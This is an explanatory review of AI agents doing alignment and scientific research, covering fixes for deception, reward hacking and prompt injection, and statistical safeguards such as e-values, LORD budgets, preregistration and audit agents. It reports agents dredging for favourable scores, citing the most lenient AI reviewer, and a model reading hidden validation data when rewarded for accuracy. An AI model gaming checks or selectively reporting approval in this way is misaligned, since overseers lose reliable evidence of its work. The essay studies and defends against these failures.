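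A similar experiment on prompt injection had a more mixed result. A team that optimised for one benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it, but its winning method widened the gap by 12% on a second benchmark and closed 2% on a third. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to the benchmark it was optimised for. However, it also closed 69% of the gap on InjecAgent, which tests models that use tools. InjecAgent was the main experiment's withheld benchmark for prompt injection, so this narrow method would have easily passed that test. A good result on one withheld benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a fix is general, and the Petri audits matter more.

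The tests in the two studies also differed in difficulty. The August researchers required each withheld benchmark to test the same mechanism as the search benchmarks. For example, if the agents had worked on models that lie under pressure, the withheld benchmark could not be about models that lie because someone tells them to. That is a reasonable check for overfitting, but moving a method from chat to coding is a much harder test.

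The standard for success was also lower in August, when a method succeeded if it beat an untrained model. By a similar standard, which requires only that the strong model beat its weak teacher, three of the four April transfers to maths and coding succeeded, compared with ten out of ten tests in August. If the one failure was equally likely to occur in any of these 14 tests, there was a 29% chance that it would occur in April. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the August methods were more general.

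The jailbreak experiment is better evidence, because it changed the number of benchmarks while keeping the type of task the same. Chen and colleagues did not separately test the other changes, such as submitting models or having code reviewed, and the August agents also ran on a newer version of Claude. These results suggest that optimising several benchmarks together helps a method carry over to similar tests. Neither study shows that doing so would have fixed the April method that failed on coding.

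### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

The August study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each had up to eight hours to write down a training method, and together they proposed 30, covering seven of the ten failures. The research team implemented each proposal and trained the model with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures.

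Unlike the people, the agents could see a score and try again. On six of the seven failures, they needed these retries to beat the best human proposal, which took their team between 2.8 and 14.5 hours. On the seventh, reward hacking, they beat it at once because every human proposal scored zero. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

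The size of the agents' advantage depends heavily on how the results are summarized. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. But the 85% averages only the winners, each the best of a long search, while the 20% averages every human proposal. In the main run, the agents' winner closed 82% of the gap and the best human proposal closed about 68%. That comparison is still uneven, because the agents' winner was the best of 163 attempts made with feedback and the human one was the best of six made without it.

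The two deception methods were also similar. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives to a plain question. A fairer experiment would give researchers the same tools and number of attempts as the agents, or allow each agent only one attempt.

To test whether human ideas helped the agents, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents did not need human ideas to get started on these problems. People still had to choose the failures, select the benchmarks and decide which methods to forbid.

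### A search on a production model

For its last experiment, the August study switched to one of Anthropic's own models. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent could create training data but not new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

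This looks much better than the 0.5 points on Sonnet 4, but the two experiments tested different things. In April, the researchers took a method from small models and tried it on a large one. In August, the agent searched on the large model directly, so nothing had to transfer between models. The August result shows that such a search can work on a production model, but it doesn't show whether methods from small models will.

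In this experiment, the agent optimised its score on the Petri audit, which the main experiments had used as a withheld test. The 65% is the best result from more than 50 solutions on the same kind of audit that guided the search, and the study reports no separate withheld test for this model. The gap between 65% and 72% could be wider on a new set of scenarios.

Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure by number of training examples, but that procedure has to prepare a model for far more than ten failures. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on them.

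### Problems without a reliable score

The agents in both studies could tell whether they were making progress because a server gave them a numerical score. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with one objective measure of success for the April study, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that some of the most important safety work has no such measure. They focus on tasks that lack clear criteria and that people judge badly in systematic ways, such as deciding whether a test measures what matters, or combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of whether a new model is safe to release. They argue that agents could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone.

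Chen and colleagues reply that their study avoids this danger because it uses benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, to determine whether a fix works. That is true of the agents' search, but interpreting the results still requires judgement. The benchmarks suggest that the deception method solved most of the problem, while the audit suggests about a quarter. Further optimisation can't settle which figure is closer to how the model would behave in use. Some failures are also too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

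The study's evidence may also be less independent than it looks, because Claude models designed the methods, reviewed the code, invented the audit scenarios, judged the conversations and looked for cheating. If the models share a blind spot about some kind of deception, several of these checks could miss it. More audits by the same models would make the result look more certain without correcting the error.

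Bowkis and colleagues add that training agents to win human approval will concentrate their mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Selection alone can have a similar effect. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 2% of flawed safety arguments and an agent submits 100 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 87%, assuming the reviewer's mistakes are independent. Researchers can check the winner on a benchmark against new data, but for a safety argument the new data may be the behaviour of a model that its developer has already released.

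Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually be used to train agents to evaluate work that people find hard to judge. Such a method would have to work on tasks very different from the ones agents developed it on. In the April study, the researchers could tell which methods worked on new tasks only because they had the correct answers, which the PGR formula requires. Without reliable answers, they could not calculate a PGR, and a failed method might look the same as a successful one.

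## Proposals to make agents test and limit their own claims

Outside researchers found most of the dredging described so far by withholding test data, rerunning the agents or reading their logs. Several groups propose building such checks into the research. An agent would have to try to refute its claim, count every test against a fixed error budget, or hand over its full record for an audit.

### A refutation with every claim

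Fa and Culjak, whose two agents reached opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression, propose that authors publish each agent-assisted claim together with their best attempt to refute it. The agent that produced the analysis would also criticize it, suggesting other explanations and running the checks most likely to overturn the result if it came from confounding, biased selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice. Authors would submit a package that reviewers can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Everyone would treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirmed it.

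Researchers under pressure to publish have often skipped additional checks. Fa and Culjak argue mainly that this is harder to excuse when a check takes almost no effort. They have not tested whether their standard would make published results more reliable.

A search for refutations also has a multiple-comparisons problem. If an agent runs 20 independent checks at the 0.05 threshold, even a true claim will probably fail at least one, and a hostile reviewer could publish only the failed check. Fa and Culjak told the agent to find the null result on vitamin D, so it is no better as a refutation than the opposite result is as proof. Reviewers would need to say how many checks they ran, just as authors should.

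### Adding up evidence with e-values

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that automates a related kind of testing and limits how often it is wrong. One agent reads a hypothesis and a description of the available datasets, but not the data, and designs an experiment. A language model then rates the experiment's relevance, and POPPER discards the experiment if the rating is low. Otherwise, a second agent writes and runs the code and reports a p-value. POPPER adds this to the evidence so far and either stops or designs another experiment.

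With ordinary p-values, each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect.

An e-value works like the payout on a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected payout is at most $1. This holds even if the gambler reinvests the payout in further bets and uses earlier results to choose the next bet or decide when to quit. The payout can reach $10 at most 10% of the time, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above $1. A researcher who multiplies the e-values together and rejects the null hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α therefore has a false positive probability of at most α, however many tests they run.

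POPPER uses this conversion, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

With κ = 0.5, a p-value of p multiplies the total by 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, a higher one shrinks it, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. With α = 0.1, the total has to reach 10. Huang and colleagues give the example of testing whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling molecule in the immune system.

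| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the gene's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Is the gene active in the same tissues as the pathway's genes? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Do variants that affect the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | None | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Do rare variants of the gene go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

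The third test produced no p-value. The total Huang and colleagues report implies that POPPER counted it as the worst possible result, which is the cautious choice. Allowing repeated testing makes the standard for a single test stricter, since one test can reach 10 on its own only with a p-value of 0.0025 or less.

On three sets of hypotheses, with a target error rate of 10%, POPPER wrongly confirmed 8 to 10% of the hypotheses that the researchers had made false by shuffling the data. It confirmed 58 to 64% of the true ones. When the researchers instead combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which does not correct for stopping early, the error rate was 17 to 31%. Nine computational biologists did about as well as POPPER on one set and took almost ten times as long, though a comparison with so few people could detect only large differences.

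Fa and Culjak cite POPPER as evidence that their standard is feasible, but criticise it for analysing only existing data. POPPER also differs from their standard in that it tries to refute the null hypothesis, so a successful "falsification" supports the agent's claim. It can leave a claim unconfirmed but never declares one false. In the example, the first test found nothing and only halved the total.

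The guarantee also requires tests that would find nothing, except by chance, if the gene does not regulate interleukin-2. The second test may not meet this requirement, because immune cells could use the gene and the pathway for unrelated reasons. When Huang and colleagues removed the relevance check, the error rate on one set rose to 34%. The check is somewhat lenient, since it rated 85% of 90 proposed tests as strongly relevant, while human raters passed 77%. Shuffling the data removes many confounded correlations along with the real effects, so the error rate on real data is probably higher than the measured one.

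### Charging every test to a budget

POPPER limits errors for one hypothesis at a time. An agent that works through hundreds needs a rule that covers all of them, and it can't wait for the full list of p-values because each result affects what it does next. Online false-discovery control is designed for this situation. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses a version called LORD, which treats the permitted error as money. The agent starts with a small sum, spends some on every test and earns more with each discovery. The threshold for test number t is

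α_t = γ_t × W₀ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γ_(t − τ) over earlier discoveries)

Here α is the target false discovery rate, W₀ is the starting error allowance, and each τ is the number of a test that produced a discovery. The weights γ sum to at most 1 and determine how quickly the agent uses its error allowance. In Sargsyan's example, α is 0.05, W₀ is 0.005, and the first two weights are about 0.0535 and 0.0116.

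| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.138 | 0.00093 | No |

The second threshold is 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.0535 × 0.045, or 0.00247, and nearly all of it comes from the first discovery. With an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, the second test would have passed as well.

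The order of the tests matters a great deal. An agent that makes no discovery in its first 99 tests would need a p-value below about 0.000002 on the hundredth. A Bonferroni correction for 100 planned tests would require only a p-value below 0.0005.

Sargsyan's main contribution is making the accounting compulsory. A single function tests each hypothesis by running the experiment, computing the threshold from past results, making the decision and updating the budget. Code that uses this function but skips the update would not compile.

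In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true, testing each at 0.05 found 64% of the real effects (about 128), but 41% of the reported discoveries (about 90) were false. LORD, which decides on each hypothesis without waiting for later p-values, found 29% of the real effects (about 58) and averaged fewer than one false discovery. Its false discovery rate was 1.1%, well below the 5% limit. Under the same assumptions, a standard procedure that waits for all 2,000 p-values would find about 79 real effects and four false ones, so an agent that can wait should do so.

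### When the p-values or the count are wrong

A budget cannot correct invalid p-values, as Sargsyan shows with five proposed improvements to a program that classifies wines. A common test that reuses overlapping parts of the data gave three of them p-values below 0.0001, well below the LORD thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave p-values of 0.125 or more for all five. At a threshold of 0.05, the test on overlapping data falsely reported a difference 37% of the time when there was none.

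Sargsyan proposes having fixed code choose and run the test on data that the agent's code can't read. To test the barrier, Sargsyan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs under a prompt that rewarded only validation accuracy and told it to load any validation data it could find. Every working program read the validation file when it was accessible, and none could when the operating system hid it. With ordinary instructions, no program tried to read it. The main system does not yet use this barrier.

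Because the agent chooses each hypothesis after seeing earlier results, each one needs its own validation data. Splitting 10,000 examples among 100 hypotheses leaves 100 for each, which raises the standard error of an accuracy near 50% from 0.5 to 5 percentage points. The Thresholdout algorithm would let the agent reuse the same data, but it would add noise to the results.

The budget covers only the tests run through the program, not the comparisons that an agent skips after looking at a chart. POPPER reduces this problem by hiding the data from the agent that designs the tests. Restarting the program also resets the budget, so a laboratory would have to keep one budget for all runs on a dataset.

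Interpretability researchers who calculate p-values by comparing their results with null networks would need more than 3,700 such networks to reach the first threshold in the table.

### Committing to a plan in advance

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, also limits the choices they can make after seeing results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* offers a template for studies in which the agents are the subjects. In it, researchers state the exact model version, the full prompts, the planned tests, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. The paper shows why this matters with 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a later estimate. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

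A preregistered plan gives little protection if the researcher has already run it in private. Researchers can do this with a released model, whereas a survey has no results to see until someone conducts it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers commit to running their plan on the first suitable model released after they preregister. The median wait for such a model would have been about ten days.

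Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two questions where the true effect was zero. In one, the models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day should have been chosen half the time, and they counted 53% or more as a p-hacked result. This happened 44 times, and in 32 of those cases (73%) the result did not carry over to the next model with the same combination. On the other question, 17 of 23 p-hacked results did not carry over. They also preregistered a test of their own method, in which six of seven p-hacked results did not carry over.

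Many of these results were probably luck. About a quarter of all the valid diary results reached 53%, so a combination that had worked on one model was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next. The protocol handles this kind of luck well, but the researchers did not try prompts tuned to mislead many models at once, which might work on new models more often. The protocol also doesn't suit a study of one particular network, because testing a different model would not answer the same question.

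An agent can also preregister its own research plan. In a system for brain-imaging studies, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, have an agent specify the effect, its direction, the datasets, the variables to adjust for and the tests it may run. The system locks this plan before it reads any outcome data. Fixed code then runs the analysis and applies up to five checks:

- The result is significant after correction for the number of tests, using the largest of the numbers declared, logged and actually run.
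- The analysis adjusts for any measured difference in site, scanner or software that is related to the comparison.
- The sample is large enough to detect a modest effect.
- At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree.
- The effect appears again in independent data.

Wei and colleagues tested CONFIRM on 150 claims with deliberate flaws, such as one based on a comparison of patients and healthy people scanned mostly at different sites. CONFIRM accepted at most 3% of them, and none when it applied all five checks. Four other methods, two of which used language models as judges, accepted 23 to 38%. The comparison favours CONFIRM, because the researchers designed the flaws to violate the requirements that its code checks. CONFIRM could still accept a claim distorted by a confounder that nobody measured.

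### Auditing the research record

Someone other than the author can also check the work afterwards. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves its queries, results, reasoning and code at every step. A separate audit agent can search these records, trace a claim to the analysis behind it and rerun that analysis.

The researchers tested the auditor on 50 claims from a project on classifying stars, 25 of which they had altered to make the results look better. An auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol got an F1 score of 0.965, where 1 means finding every altered claim and flagging no others. It scored 0.268 when given only the final report.

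Eight people then had an hour each to find errors that the researchers had planted in a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and four also had the saved records and an audit agent. The second group found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, 14 times the first group's average of 0.25. That ratio is very imprecise because the first group found only one planted error in total, and one more would have halved the ratio to seven. The study also can't separate the benefit of the records from that of the audit agent, since the first group had neither.

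A dredged result can match its records perfectly, unlike the planted errors, which made the paper contradict the records. Auditors therefore have to look specifically for selection. In a gene study, the biologist working with DiscoveryAgent noticed that it often ran many tests and emphasised those that passed strict filters.

Audit agents did help with other problems. One traced suspicious predictions to a download of test data, and the researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with tighter controls. In the gene study, an audit agent rechecked a finding that a class of genes was unusually rich in drug targets. After the agent adjusted for how thoroughly scientists had annotated each gene, only the result for small-molecule drugs held up. This check resembles the refutation that Fa and Culjak recommend.

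### Testing whether the experiments mattered

An agent's result can be real even if its experiments contributed nothing, because the model might have produced the same answer from what it already knew. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a Discovery Certification Protocol to check for this. Researchers register the task, model, budget and scoring rules before the agent starts, and the agent commits to its final result before anyone scores it on sealed data. The protocol then has these stages:

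1. Check that the result beats a baseline by a useful margin on the sealed data.
2. Give new agents the same model, starting information and web pages, but none of the first agent's experimental results. If any of them matches its score, by whatever method, the claim fails.
3. As an optional stage, continue the research from a saved point with either real feedback or uninformative feedback, and compare the outcomes.

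The first stage addresses dredging directly, because the agent can't use the sealed score to choose among its attempts. In the second stage, the strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on the number of new agents. If none of 96 succeeds, the researchers can be 99% confident that the chance of success is below 4.7% (1 − 0.01^(1/96)).

Ning and colleagues audited two projects based on real data, one about yachts and one about radar signals, and none of the 96 new agents matched either result. The task made success unlikely, though, because each result was a table of 16 scores and the new agents knew only the two that everyone received, while the original agent had measured eight.

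In repeat runs with real feedback, the agent reached the original score in 9 of 30 attempts on the yacht data and 16 of 30 on the radar data, but it never did so with uninformative feedback. The feedback seems useful, but the audits did not meet all the protocol's requirements for the third stage, so Ning and colleagues call both inconclusive. One certified score does not show that the same agent would usually reach it again.

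Two other projects passed all three stages, which took several hundred agent sessions each and cost $54 and $61. The researchers ran all these audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, which would require an independent authority.

### Verifiers that share the author's errors

Suppose 10% of an agent's reports contain a serious error, and a verifier misses 20% of those errors. After one check, 2% of reports still contain a serious error. A second verifier would reduce this to 0.4% if its misses were independent of the first's, but would not reduce it at all if it missed the same errors. Fa and Culjak propose using the same agent as author and critic, which runs this risk.

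The CONFIRM study shows that giving one model several roles may help little. One method it tested was a panel of three GPT-5.5 reviewers, acting as statistician, neuroscientist and methods expert, who all had to approve a claim. The panel still accepted 23% of the flawed claims. The language-model methods accepted most claims in which site differences could explain the apparent effect, even though the reviewers had the figures showing this.

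POPPER depends on one model to design the tests, judge their relevance and interpret the p-values. When Huang and colleagues used a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, the error rate on one set of hypotheses rose to 78%, despite the 10% guarantee. That guarantee requires valid tests, which the weaker model did not supply.

Fixed code is the best-supported remedy when someone can write the rule down. When Wei and colleagues required claims accepted by the panel to pass CONFIRM too, the share of flawed claims accepted fell from 23% to zero, and no literature-supported claim that the panel had accepted was lost. Using a verifier from another developer might also help. DiscoveryAgent relied largely on Claude models, but its auditor ran on GPT-5.6 in the test with altered claims. Queen and colleagues did not compare it with a Claude auditor, so the study doesn't show how much changing the model helped.

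### Choosing a verifier that agrees

A developer can also dredge for approval by trying several verifiers and reporting only the one that approves. The agents that wrote the two rejected papers on open-ended questions did something similar when they cited approval from the most lenient of their AI reviewers.

Developers can prevent this by choosing the verifier before they have results and counting every attempt. CONFIRM's users decide in advance how many checks a claim must pass. Under the certification protocol, every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed error allowance, even if it fails or stops early. Developers can also test a verifier on deliberately flawed claims to see whether it is too lenient, at least for the kinds of flaw included in the test.

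An agent can also keep revising a claim until the verifier accepts it. To test this, Wei and colleagues had an agent propose 10,716 revisions of the flawed claims and applied a correction that grew stricter with the number of attempts. None of the revisions passed. Among real claims that CONFIRM had first rejected, 70 revisions passed on the data used for the search, but only 17% of those tested on new data passed again. Selection does not explain all of that drop, because only 25% of the claims accepted at the first attempt passed all five checks again on new data.

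### True findings lost to strict rules

With all five checks, CONFIRM rejected 30 of 51 claims that the published literature supports. Wei and colleagues report that 26 of the 30 did not replicate in independent data. This is good evidence that many of the rejections were reasonable, but it doesn't show that the effects are absent, because CONFIRM requires a significant result in every replication dataset. If a real effect has an 80% chance of reaching significance in each of two datasets, it will do so in both only 64% of the time.

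Researchers can keep a rejected claim as a lead for further work. For this purpose, CONFIRM has a looser standard that applies only the first two of its five checks and labels the result an early finding. The looser standard accepted 55% of the literature-supported claims, compared with 41% under all five checks, and no more than 3% of the flawed ones.

More data can also recover real effects without loosening the rules. Sargsyan repeated the classifier experiment on a larger artificial dataset, with about 720 held-out examples for each of five proposed changes. The same strict procedure found all three real improvements and rejected the two changes that made no difference.
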